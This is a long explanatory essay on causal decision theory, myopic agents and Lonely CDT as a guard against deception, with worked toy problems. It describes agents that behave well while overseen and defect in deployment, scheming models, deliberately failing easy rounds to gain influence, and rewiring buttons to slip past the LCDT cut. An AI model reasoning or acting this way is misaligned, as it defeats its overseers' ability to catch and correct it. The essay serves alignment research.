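# Myopic agents and multi-step planning: can a causal decision theory plan without modelling its influence on its own later choices?

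## How a causal decision theory plans, and what makes an agent myopic

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that a rational agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, and AI researchers now use it to model how an artificial agent might choose. A myopic agent ignores some or all later effects of its acts when choosing. Some AI safety researchers would like to build such agents because an agent that does not look ahead has little to gain from deceiving the people who supervise it.

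The first step of a plan, however, is often worth nothing unless the agent also takes the later steps. An agent that values its acts by their consequences must therefore count its own later acts among those consequences.

### A single choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to hold her chance of passing fixed while comparing the two acts, although studying raises it.

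Suppose passing raises her utility by 10, studying lowers it by 2, and studying raises her chance of passing from 30 to 80 per cent. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3. If she mistakenly treats her chance of passing as fixed, studying comes out 2 worse than not studying, whatever that chance is.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The student's graph has an arrow from "study" to "pass", and both have arrows to her utility. "Study" is a decision node, a variable whose value some agent chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses graphs of this kind to work out what an AI system has reason to influence. In its models, every ordinary variable has a function that fixes how it depends on the variables pointing into it. A decision node has no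 such function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

The model can also include the student's diligence. Diligent students study more, and they also pass more often for other reasons, such as having gone to the lectures. A friend who hears that the student studied should think her more diligent, and so more likely to pass for these other reasons too. But the student would be wrong to count that as a benefit of studying, because studying tonight does not change whether she went to the lectures. CDT separates the effect of studying from what it reveals about her diligence by intervening on the study variable. An intervention, written do(study), sets the variable's value from outside and ignores every arrow that leads into it.

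Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the rule for one choice as follows. The agent picks the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$EU(a)=\sum_e P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e), \qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

Here $e$ is what the agent observes after acting, $u(e)$ is the utility of $e$, and $s$ is the hidden state of the world, such as the student's diligence. CDT weights each hidden state by $P(s)$, the agent's belief before it acts. Evidential decision theory, CDT's main rival, weights it by $P(s\mid a)$ instead, so an act can score well merely because it is evidence of a favourable hidden state.

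### Two choices, and self-influence

Suppose the student has to decide on Monday whether to borrow the textbook, which costs her 1 in trouble, and on Tuesday whether to study. Without the book, studying lifts her chance of passing only to 40 per cent. The four possible courses have these expected utilities:

| | Studies on Tuesday | Does not study |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows the book on Monday | 5 | 2 |
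| Does not borrow it | 2 | 3 |

Borrowing is the better choice on Monday if she will study with the book and would not study without it. It is the worse choice if she will not study either way. To value Monday's act she needs the probabilities of her own acts on Tuesday. Write $a_1$ for the act now, $a_2$ for the later act, and $U(a_1,a_2)$ for the expected utility of doing one and then the other. With nothing to observe in between, the value of the first act is

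$$EU(a_1)=\sum_{a_2} P(a_2\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))\;U(a_1,a_2).$$

If she thinks she is 90 per cent likely to study with the book and 10 per cent likely without it, borrowing is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. Not borrowing is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9, so she should go to the library.

Monday's act appears twice in that formula. In $U(a_1,a_2)$ it changes what studying will achieve, since studying works better with the book. In $P(a_2\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))$ it changes how likely she is to study. This second effect is self-influence, the effect of an agent's present act on its own later decisions, and it enters the calculation only through that probability. An agent could in principle know all about the first effect while knowing nothing about its self-influence.

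Real plans also have to respond to what turns up on the way. The library may have lent the book to someone else. Everitt, Leike and Hutter deal with this by giving the agent a policy $\pi$ that takes the whole history so far, acts as well as observations, and returns the next act. For two steps, their sequential version of CDT gives the first act the value

$$V^{\pi}(a_1)=\sum_{e_1}P(e_1\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))\Big(u(e_1)+\sum_{e_2}P(e_2\mid a_1,e_1,\mathrm{do}(a_2))\,u(e_2)\Big),\qquad a_2=\pi(a_1,e_1).$$

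The agent works backwards from the last step. For every history that could precede that step, it finds the best last act. It then values the first act on the assumption that it will choose the best last act for whichever history occurs. The result is a contingent plan, whose later steps depend on what the agent observes. The agent still influences its own later choices, because $a_1$ is an input to $\pi$, but the probability of each later act, given the history, is now 1 or 0. The student will study if and only if she has the book, so borrowing is now worth 5 and not borrowing is worth 3.

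The world model in this theory also contains beliefs about the agent's own acts. The agent uses them to learn about the hidden state from what it has already done, while the policy specifies what it will do. Some dispute whether an agent may hold such beliefs at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, held that an agent cannot predict an act while deliberating about it, and James Joyce replied that it may sensibly do both. The two-step formula above needs a probability only for the later act, not for the one now under deliberation. Decision theorists also disagree about whether the agent should predict that later act or choose it now as part of a plan.

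An agent can gain a lot of money by influencing its own later choices, as a variation on Newcomb's problem from Everitt, Leike and Hutter illustrates. In the original problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds a million if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already inside, and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars. In the variation, the agent may first pay 300,000 dollars for a contract that obliges it to hand over another 2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if it is offered the contract before the prediction. Taking both boxes would then leave it 1,000 dollars worse off than taking only the opaque box, so it will take only the opaque box. The predictor foresees this, and the agent leaves with about 700,000 dollars.

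Signing that contract looks like mild self-modification, since the agent pays to change how it will later choose, while borrowing a textbook looks like an ordinary first step in a plan. But the formula uses the same term, $P(a_2\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))$, for both, so it is hard to remove the agent's ability to modify itself in this way without also removing its ability to plan.

### What people mean by myopia

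The simplest kind of myopia concerns time. Designers of learning agents often multiply reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and reward two steps away for 0.81. With a factor of zero, only the present step counts. A short horizon has a similar effect, because the agent ignores everything after a cut-off. A student who cared only about Monday would see the trouble of borrowing the book but none of the benefit, and so wouldn't borrow it.

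Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, thought this time-limited myopia too weak for their purposes and its horizon too hard to set. They cite a result by Krueger and colleagues that short-term incentives with a zero discount factor do not wholly remove the incentive for far-sighted behaviour. Nobody knows how to choose the horizon, since an agent with too short a horizon is useless and one with too long a horizon may have time to deceive. An agent that is unsure which time step it occupies may also act for the benefit of later steps, because it could be at one of them. Planning suffers too, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter point out, because an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead can plan an act and then change its mind when the time comes to take it. An agent with one fixed end date does not have this problem.

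An agent can also be short-sighted by ignoring effects that pass through certain variables, no matter when those effects occur. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) describes this broader kind of myopia as optimising through some channels of influence and not others. For example, when someone's beliefs disagree with the world, they should change their beliefs, even though changing the world would also make the two match.

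Everitt, Carey and colleagues use causal graphs to make the idea exact. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to more utility. They prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to utility. Specifying policies for the later decisions reduces a problem with several decisions to that case. Once the student's policy for Tuesday is specified, "study" becomes an ordinary variable on a path from "borrow" to utility, so her graph allows an incentive to steer her own later studying.

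Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a method for building agents. Their example is a content recommender that could raise its score by making its users' preferences more predictable. The designers mark those preferences as "delicate". When the agent evaluates an act, it assumes the preferences are what they would have been under some default act, and counts only effects that reach its reward without passing through them. The agent then has no incentive to manipulate users, but it may still change their preferences by accident, so the method is safe only where such accidents do little harm. The method also needs a causal model of the situation, because experiments alone cannot reveal the effects along chosen paths over more than one time step.

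Farquhar and colleagues fill in the agent's later acts using the policy it currently expects its future self to follow. That policy still responds to whatever the present act changes through the permitted paths, so the agent can plan many steps ahead while ignoring only the effects that pass through its users' preferences. Whether an agent can still plan when it ignores some causal paths therefore depends on which paths it ignores. Lonely CDT, proposed by Shimi and Hubinger, cuts every path at the point where it reaches another decision, including the agent's own later decisions. It still fully counts distant effects that don't pass through any agent.

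### Trained on one step at a time

People also call an agent myopic because of how it was trained. Myopic training rewards a system only for its present step, while myopic cognition means that the system's own goals concern only that step. There is some reason to expect myopic training to push a system toward myopic cognition. Demski considers a predictor that learns from one question at a time and could spoil its answer to one question to make the next one easier. It would do worse on the first question, and the gain on the second would reinforce whatever produced the second answer, not the earlier sacrifice. Over many rounds, training should remove the tendency to make such sacrifices. Demski offers this as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can make it formal.

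Even if the argument holds, it is about which behaviour training favours, and quite different aims can produce the same behaviour. As Demski also notes, a trained system with goals of its own could give short-sighted answers throughout training while caring about later outcomes. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* is about such models, which behave well in training to serve goals that extend beyond the training episode. A record of good one-step behaviour would not distinguish them from systems that care only about one step.

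An agent that cares about only one step can also reason about later ones. Suppose the tutor grades the student on Monday evening, for Monday's act alone, and gives high marks for borrowing the book because it will probably help her pass. If she wants only Monday's mark, she does best by working out what the tutor expects to happen on Tuesday, so her myopic motive leads her to think ahead. Similarly, if an overseer bases the reward for each step on its expected long-run effects, a system trained on single steps may well learn to reason about those effects.

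### Why anyone wants a myopic agent

Interest in myopia comes mostly from worry about deception. Shimi and Hubinger would like to forbid only deceptive behaviour, but nobody has defined deception precisely enough to do that, and checking each case is hopeless when deceiving is easier than detecting the deception. A painting program, for example, might find an obscure picture to copy far more easily than its owners could discover the copying. Shimi and Hubinger therefore look for a broader property that rules out deception along with other things, an idea they take from Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), where corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Deception usually means giving something up now for a later gain. A system that wants something its developers would not allow has to pass up chances to take it, behave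 well while they are watching, and wait. An agent that gives the later gain no weight has no reason to make the earlier sacrifice.

Borrowing a textbook follows the same pattern, an inconvenience on Monday for a benefit later in the week, and banning that pattern entirely would rule out most useful work. Designers therefore want to remove only part of the reasoning behind it. They could make the agent ignore utility after some date, effects that run through particular variables, or the dependence of its later decisions on the present one. In the last case, the student would still know that studying goes better with the book, but she would treat her chance of studying as fixed, much as the student in the encyclopedia's example treated her chance of passing. Which of these can a designer remove and still have an agent that plans?

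## Lonely CDT: cutting an agent's influence on other decisions

An agent with a discount factor of zero should never sacrifice anything for later reward. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) describe several ways such an agent could still act patiently, most of them involving a button.

### The button problem

Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and reduces the reward in the next one by 10. Refraining changes neither reward. Because refraining sacrifices reward now for a later gain, it stands in for deception here, so Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses. They assume that the agent's utility is the reward it receives. Within a single episode, pressing seems better by 1.

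But suppose the agents in successive episodes could make a deal that each refrains if and only if its predecessor refrained. Each gets 0 if they all keep the deal, whereas if they all press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. The deal is therefore worth 9 to each agent within its own episode, so even an agent that cares only about that episode has a reason to accept.

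The agents can't negotiate across episodes, but they may not need to. They all reason alike and can know that they do, so an agent that finds itself refraining can infer that its predecessor probably refrained too. This is called superrationality, and it can work even if the agents don't resemble each other closely. If an agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice as its own with probability $p$, it expects $1-10p$ if it presses and $-10(1-p)$ if it refrains. Refraining has the higher expected value when $p$ is above 0.55.

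A CDT agent would reject this argument, which relies on evidential decision theory. The agent's predecessor has already acted, so pressing is better by 1 whatever the predecessor did. A zero discount factor therefore determines which rewards an agent cares about, but not how it reasons about getting them.

CDT doesn't help if the agent is unsure which step it is in. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that a press takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability $q$ to already being past that step expects $1-10q$ from pressing, so it refrains once $q$ exceeds 10 per cent. The press may cause the agent's own loss, so CDT has to count that loss. A model that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployment is in much the same position.

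An agent's uncertainty about who it is can have the same effect. Suppose two myopic players in a prisoner's dilemma get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If there is an even chance that the game swaps their moves, each player's expected payoff is 0.5 whenever exactly one of them chooses to defect. Cooperating is then better whether the other player cooperates (1 instead of 0.5) or defects (0.5 instead of −1), although neither player cares about the other or about the future.

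A simpler problem is that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Any sequence of acts fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this problem will matter much in practice, because a goal like "do well in training" seems more complicated than most objectives developers would train for.

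### Learners that ignore the future and cooperate with it

A year earlier, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had found patient behaviour in very simple learning systems with a zero discount factor. Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The reward at each step depends on the present act and the previous one:

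| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Always cooperating yields 0 per step and always defecting yields −0.5, but an agent that cares only about the present step should defect. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

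Learners trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes well-rewarded acts more likely, almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still ignored the future, but those that happened to cooperate built up better records, so selection favoured them.

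Some populations failed even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time scale could not be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that cooperating was correlated with higher reward, because a learner inclined to cooperate now probably also cooperated a step ago, and so tends to collect a higher reward now. To check this, they ran Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each act, with a zero discount factor and no selection among learners. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

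The table shows how that can happen. If both previous acts were equally common, the learner would estimate 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and would defect. But it mostly repeats its previous act, so most of its experience of defecting comes right after defecting, when defecting yields −0.5, and most of its experience of cooperating comes right after cooperating, when cooperating yields 0. The two estimates move toward each other, and the cooperation persists. This is the same confusion of evidence with effect as in the button deal, although this system is far too simple to reason about deals.

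As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that whichever learner arrived next benefited from a cooperative act. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of the plain learners, although it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. These results come from tiny systems (the policy in the REINFORCE runs was a single number), so they show that the mechanisms exist but provide little evidence about how strong they are in large models.

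Later work has mostly applied the point to practical systems. *MONA* (2025) relies on myopic training, so it still matters how well such training keeps an agent short-sighted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommender systems, which often choose each item for its immediate score. If that score estimates long-term engagement, and the company keeps retraining the system on it, the system's effective horizon may be as long as the longest one in its metrics. How much practical difficulties reduce this influence is still an open question.

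Newer evidence bears on the assumption that a trained agent wants reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader over the other authority. This difference grew over a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, while the differences measured between other authorities stayed near zero.

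So the assumption behind the button problem is less hypothetical than it was in 2021. But the measure is not a test for myopia, because it does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect a longer-term aim.

### The definition of LCDT

Xu and Hubinger concluded that these agents were too clever in the wrong way, and they sketched a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, cheat on deals of the kind described above, and never consider which step or simulation it was in. It would never accept a loss now on the grounds that a past self might have created it only on that condition, and it would never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. CDT meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because a CDT agent can gain by becoming an agent that keeps such deals, much as the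 agent in the Newcomb variation gained by signing a contract.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* grew out of this search. Lonely CDT (LCDT) is CDT with an extra operation on the causal graph just before the choice:

1. Take the graph of the situation, with agent labels that mark which nodes are agents' decisions.
2. Find every path from the present decision to any other decision node, including the agent's own later ones, and cut the last link of each path.
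3. Fill each decision node that has lost a link with fixed probabilities, by averaging over a prior for what the agent will do now.
4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility in the resulting graph, as CDT would.

Write $d$ for the decisions downstream of the present act $a$, and $U(a,d)$ for the expected utility of the two together. CDT weights each $d$ by $P(d\mid \mathrm{do}(a))$. LCDT uses

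$$EU_{L}(a)=\sum_{d}P_0(d)\,U(a,d),\qquad P_0(d)=\sum_{a'}P_0(a')\,P(d\mid \mathrm{do}(a')),$$

where $P_0(a')$ is the prior over the agent's own present act. The act under consideration no longer affects the weights.

Suppose a robot wants a door open, and a person nearby will open it with probability 0.9 if the robot asks and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the robot's prior probability of asking is 0.5, then under $P_0$ the chance of an open door is 0.5 whether it asks or not. If asking takes any effort, the robot stays silent.

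The act still appears in $U(a,d)$, so effects that don't pass through other decisions still count in full. Nobody knows how to compute the prior properly. Shimi and Hubinger point out that the prior makes no difference in their own test problems. It matters only when the agent's act and some later decision both influence the same outcome, as is normal in a plan with several steps.

LCDT cuts the links from the agent's action to other decisions only when the agent is choosing. The agent can still learn, and keep improving, an accurate model in which it does influence people. When a commenter objected that a capable agent would notice the missing links, Hubinger answered that the agent may know they exist but doesn't count them when choosing. The agent also wouldn't decide to drop LCDT, because changing its decision rule works through its later decisions, and LCDT gives that influence no weight.

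LCDT therefore turns down the button deal, as CDT does, but unlike CDT it sees no point in becoming an agent that would accept. It doesn't solve the rest of the button problem. In the version with the 1,000-step threshold, the penalty affects the reward without passing through anyone's decision, so LCDT has no link to cut, and an LCDT agent that is unsure enough which step it is on will refrain. A commenter on the LCDT post similarly worried that someone could simulate a thousand copies of the agent and reward them all for a particular act. And because LCDT has no time limit, an LCDT agent whose utility covers every episode would leave even the original button alone. The deception that worried Shimi and Hubinger is different because it depends on people seeing good behaviour and deciding to trust the system.

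### Planning in a world known to be wrong

Koen Holtman, who works on a related approach called counterfactual planning, restated the theory in a comment on the post. The agent has a causal model, B, that is as accurate as it can make it. It cuts the links in B to construct a second model, C, which predicts other agents' choices less accurately than B. The agent works out the best act in C and performs that act in the real world. In the language of causal incentives, the cut removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on later decisions.

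The definition does not specify where B comes from, or how to find the decision nodes in a learned model. Holtman also asks whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. He treats this as a setting that designers could adjust to balance usefulness against protection from manipulation.

Model C can lead to very odd predictions. Joe Collman, another commenter, imagined an LCDT agent that could either remark on the weather or burn the kite that someone is flying. After the cut, burning the kite cannot change the probability that its owner will steer it left, so the agent has to predict, with some confidence, that a person is flying a kite that no longer exists. Holtman answered that the calculation still works because the owner in model C mimes flying a kite. Collman worried that a nonsensical model would lead to nonsensical choices. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence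 because it arises only at the moment of choice and does not affect learning.

In Holtman's football example, a robot close to the goal picks a corner, and the goalkeeper has to dive before seeing the shot. The shot has no influence on the dive, so LCDT has no link to cut and the robot chooses exactly as a CDT agent would. Holtman first thought that LCDT would alter the robot's picture of the goalkeeper, then agreed that it would not. An LCDT agent can predict people and take advantage of its predictions, but it ignores how its own act would change what they choose.

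### CDT and LCDT on the test problems

Shimi and Hubinger judged LCDT on problems they wrote themselves, because they had found Newcomb's problem and its relatives unclear about the trade-off between capability and deception. Some of their problems test whether the agent can still do something useful, and others reward deception to see whether the agent will deceive.

The easiest case is imitation. A human picks option a with probability ¼ and option b with probability ¾, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for making the same choice. A CDT agent picks b, for an expected utility of 0.75. The agent's choice does not influence the human's, so there is no influence for LCDT to cut, and an LCDT agent also picks b.

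Iterated imitation adds a reason to fail on purpose. Suppose there are four rounds. In the first three, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 for each match. A match in the last round pays 10. If the agent has failed all three early rounds, the human copies it in the last round and the match is certain. Otherwise the human chooses at random. Failing early yields 10, and matching early yields 3 plus half of 10, or 8. A CDT agent fails three easy rounds to gain influence over the human in the fourth. (Shimi and Hubinger's own payoffs have the same structure with a narrower margin, $2n$ against $2n-1$ for $n$ rounds.)

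The LCDT agent treats the human's last choice as a decision node, so it cuts the arrows from its own early choices into that node. If the prior gives a 50 per cent chance of a match at the end, the agent values matching early at 8 and failing early at 5. The gap is 3 whatever the probability, so the agent matches in every early round. It loses 2 in expectation as a result, which is the intended outcome.

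The (N,M)-deception problem is closer to the real worry. It adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who can't tell motorway exits apart. The agent passes through N training nodes, where an overseer watches it, and then M unobserved deployment nodes. It can't tell the nodes apart and forgets the ones it has passed. Defecting in training gives a utility of 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment gives 4. Cooperating takes the agent to the next node, except at the last node, where it gives 0.

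With one node of each kind, an agent that defects with probability $d$ expects $d+4d(1-d)=5d-4d^2$. The maximum is about 1.56, at $d=5/8$, compared with 1 for always defecting. Shimi and Hubinger quote one third as the usual answer, but that figure is for the original puzzle, which has different payoffs. How CDT handles such forgetful agents is contested, but an agent that weighs the later prize will sometimes cooperate in training to reach deployment.

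LCDT cuts the link to the overseer, so in training both acts look equally good. In deployment, defecting yields 4, and nothing else can yield more. Since the agent doesn't know where it is, it always defects, and the overseer catches it at the first training node. Shimi and Hubinger want this result. Hubinger explained in the discussion that LCDT is supposed to expose misbehaviour rather than make an agent good. An agent that misbehaves in deployment should misbehave in training too, so that developers can see the fault and correct it.

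Collman pointed out that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm caused through other agents' decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that the agent would do this in training, where people would notice. But developers would still need a way to turn an agent with visible faults into one that behaves well, and LCDT doesn't provide that.

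The discussion also described a way for an agent to get around the cut. If the agent can predict which of two buttons a person will press, it can swap the wiring behind them. This changes the consequences of the person's choice without changing the choice itself, and LCDT doesn't cut the agent's influence on the wiring because the wiring is not a decision node. The reply was that the agent would at least have no reason to hide what it had done.

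### What LCDT gives up

The drawback is clearest when the agent's payoff depends on a human's approval. The agent chooses between two acts, and a human who sees the choice gives 1 for the act they wanted and 0 for the other. CDT picks the act the human wants. LCDT cuts the link from its choice to the human's response, so it is indifferent between the acts, even if it knows which one the human would approve. If a simple comparison computes the approval instead of a human, LCDT chooses correctly.

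Shimi and Hubinger concede that this looks bad and that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". Holtman concluded that in ordinary reinforcement learning, if a person supplies the reward, every policy scores the same in model C, so the agent may as well act at random. LCDT may work very well if a sensor supplies the reward instead, and the agent also loses much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders.

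Shimi and Hubinger's answer is to use LCDT agents as simulators. Their main candidate for simulation is HCH, an imagined system in which a human answers questions with the help of copies of the same system. LCDT does better than CDT here because a CDT agent that can modify itself would alter its internal model of HCH to make it easier to predict, for instance by having it always give the same answer. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in that, and Shimi and Hubinger assume it will take the option that requires the least effort, which is to leave the model unchanged. This approach depends on labelling agents correctly. If the agent models a human as a mechanism in which no single part counts as an agent, LCDT allows it to deceive that human.

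One compromise, which Shimi and Hubinger call LCDT[N], is to let the agent count its influence through N decision nodes and cut the links after that. LCDT[0] is plain LCDT, and the theory approaches CDT as N grows. If some small N allowed useful cooperation with people and still prevented deception, designers could use it.

The benefit disappears at N = 1. In iterated imitation, arrows run directly from each early choice to the human's last one, so a single permitted step makes deliberate failure attractive. In the deception problem, the agent again considers how the overseer will react, and it no longer always defects. Asking someone to open a door and deceiving an overseer both need one link, from the agent's act to a person's decision, so no value of N allows the first and prevents the second. The agent also regains its influence over its own next decision, and LCDT[1] modifies itself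 in every test problem where it can, except plain imitation.

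## Two-step plans under Lonely CDT

An LCDT agent decides as if it had no influence on its own later decisions or on other agents' decisions. Shimi and Hubinger did not mean this to stop the agent from planning. One commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* thought it odd to call the agent myopic, since it still plans for its future impact on everything except agents. The reply was that the aim is to make an agent just short-sighted enough not to deceive anyone, while leaving it able to plan where planning is useful. "Selective myopia" might be a better name for that.

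A reader of a later post about LCDT doubted that an agent can have multi-step planning without self-modification. A CDT agent plans over several steps by treating its present act as an influence on its later acts. The reader argued that an agent that gives this influence no weight loses both abilities, and that an agent without multi-step planning seems fairly useless. The reader allowed one possible exception, for an agent that can do a great deal in a single act.

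The textbook example suggests that this is somewhat too strong. Let $s$ be the fixed probability that the student studies on Tuesday. With the same payoffs as before, borrowing the book on Monday is worth $5s+2(1-s)=2+3s$, and not borrowing it is worth $2s+3(1-s)=3-s$. Borrowing is better whenever $s$ is above 0.25. So even with her chance of studying held fixed, she can have enough reason to borrow the book because studying goes better with it.

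### A lock with two dials

None of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems is an ordinary two-step plan, but one is easy to invent. A lock has two dials, each with settings a and b, and the agent turns first one and then the other. The payoffs are:

| | Second dial at a | Second dial at b |
|---|---|---|
| First dial at a | 10 | 0 |
| First dial at b | 0 | 6 |

A CDT agent works backwards. At the second dial it will match whatever it did at the first, so turning the first dial to a leads to 10 and turning it to b leads to 6. It turns both dials to a.

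At the first dial, an LCDT agent assigns a fixed probability $q$ to turning the second dial to a. It values a at $10q$ and b at $6(1-q)$, so it prefers b if $q$ is below 0.375. At $q=0.3$, a is worth 3 and b is worth 4.2. After the agent turns the first dial to b, only the second decision remains. LCDT has no causal links to later decisions to cut, so the agent chooses as a CDT agent would, turns the second dial to b and collects 6. It has completed a two-step plan, but turning both dials to a would have earned it 10.

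The value of $q$ follows from the definition of LCDT, which averages the later choice over the agent's prior for its present one. If the later self always matches the first dial, it turns the second dial to a exactly when the first is at a. So $q$ is the probability that the agent gave to choosing a before it began to deliberate. The agent's decision therefore depends on its earlier guess about what it would decide, and an agent that expects to pick the worse plan has a reason to pick it.

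Requiring an accurate prior, one that agrees with what the agent then does, doesn't fix the problem here. If the agent is certain that it will choose a, then $q$ is 1 and it chooses a, and if it is certain that it will choose b, then $q$ is 0 and it chooses b. Both priors are accurate, but the agent loses 4 under one of them. If designers estimated the prior from past behaviour, an agent with a habit of choosing b would go on choosing it.

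In this lock, the agent makes a big mistake only if its prior strongly favours the worse plan. If that plan were worth 1 instead of 6, the agent would choose it only if $q$ were below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With an even prior, the agent picks the better of two matching plans, whatever they are worth.

Nash LCDT, a variant that Shimi and Hubinger considered, does without a prior. It cuts the same links, then assumes that the later decisions will be those that give the agent the least utility. In the lock, the worst fixed value of $q$ is exactly 0.375, which makes both settings worth 3.75, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Shimi and Hubinger found similar indifference in their approval problem. They dropped the variant partly because an agent that assumes the worst is unlikely to get much done.

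### Longer plans lose most of their value

With more dials, an even prior is no longer good enough. Suppose a lock has five dials with ten settings each, and opening it with the one correct combination is worth 10. The agent knows the combination. If it gives equal probability to every setting of each later dial, its chance of getting the other four right is 1 in 10,000, so the right first turn is worth only 0.001. A wrong first turn is worth nothing. If the effort of each turn has a disutility of 0.01, the agent leaves the lock alone, although it could open it with a total disutility of 0.05.

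The value of a correct turn grows tenfold at each dial, from 0.001 at the first to 10 at the last. If each turn carries a penalty of 0.5, an LCDT agent will set the last two dials when someone else has already set the first three, since the fourth turn is worth 1 and the fifth 10, but it will never start the sequence itself, because the first turn is worth only 0.001. In general, with $n$ dials of $k$ settings and a prize $V$, the correct first turn is worth $V/k^{\,n-1}$, so each extra dial divides its value by $k$.

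This is harmless if the turns have no downside and the agent has nothing else to do. Even a gain of 0.001 is enough for the agent to make the right first turn, then the right second one, and eventually open the lock. But most steps in real plans have some downside, if only that they take time the agent could have spent on something else.

A more generous prior helps here too. Suppose the later selves always complete a correct start and never recover from a wrong one, and the agent treats only its first turn as random. If the prior preserves the correlation among the four later turns, they are all right with probability 0.1, and the right first turn is worth 1 instead of 0.001. Taken literally, however, the definition of LCDT does not allow this. It cuts the last link of every path from the present decision to a later one. One path to the third dial runs through the second, so the definition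 also cuts the link between those two dials, and the agent treats the later turns as independent.

The same distrust of its later self can make the agent far too cautious. Suppose a narrow bridge takes three steps to cross, and reaching the other side has utility 10 while falling off has utility −20. An agent that assigns a 50% chance of falling to each of its last two steps expects to fall with probability 0.75, so stepping onto the bridge has an expected utility of $0.25\times 10-0.75\times 20=-12.5$. A CDT agent that can walk straight knows that it will do so, so it crosses.

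### Paying for information

The plans so far are fixed sequences. Once the agent knows the combination, nothing it sees along the way should change what it does. Plans that depend on new information work less well.

Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent may pay 1 to look before it opens a door. A CDT agent looks, because it will then open the right door for a total of 9, whereas guessing has an expected value of 5.

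In the causal graph, looking affects what the agent sees, and what it sees affects which door it opens. LCDT cuts the second link. If the agent now gives even odds to each door, it expects 5 from guessing and 4 from looking, because it ignores the effect of looking on its choice of door.

No prior can fix this, because the agent treats the probability $r$ that it opens the right door as fixed. It expects $10r-1$ if it looks and $10r$ if it doesn't, so looking is always worse by 1. Suppose the agent thinks it is 80 per cent likely to look, and the designers let the prior reflect how often looking leads it to the prize, so that $r$ is 0.9. The agent then expects 8 if it looks and 9 if it doesn't, so it skips the look, opens a door at random and gets 5 on average. Since the agent doesn't look whatever its prior, the only accurate prior is one under which it never looks.

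The agent never pays for information to improve its own later choices, but it can still use information it gets for free. If somebody tells it where the prize is, it opens that door, because it then has only one decision left. It would also pay up to 5 for a machine that finds the prize and opens the right door, as long as the machine isn't labelled as an agent in the causal graph.

That rules out many ordinary plans, such as a doctor ordering a blood test before choosing a drug, or a programmer running a broken program to see where it fails. The blood test helps the patient only because the doctor will prescribe differently depending on the result, and LCDT removes this influence on the later choice.

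### The paperclip factory and the choice of prior

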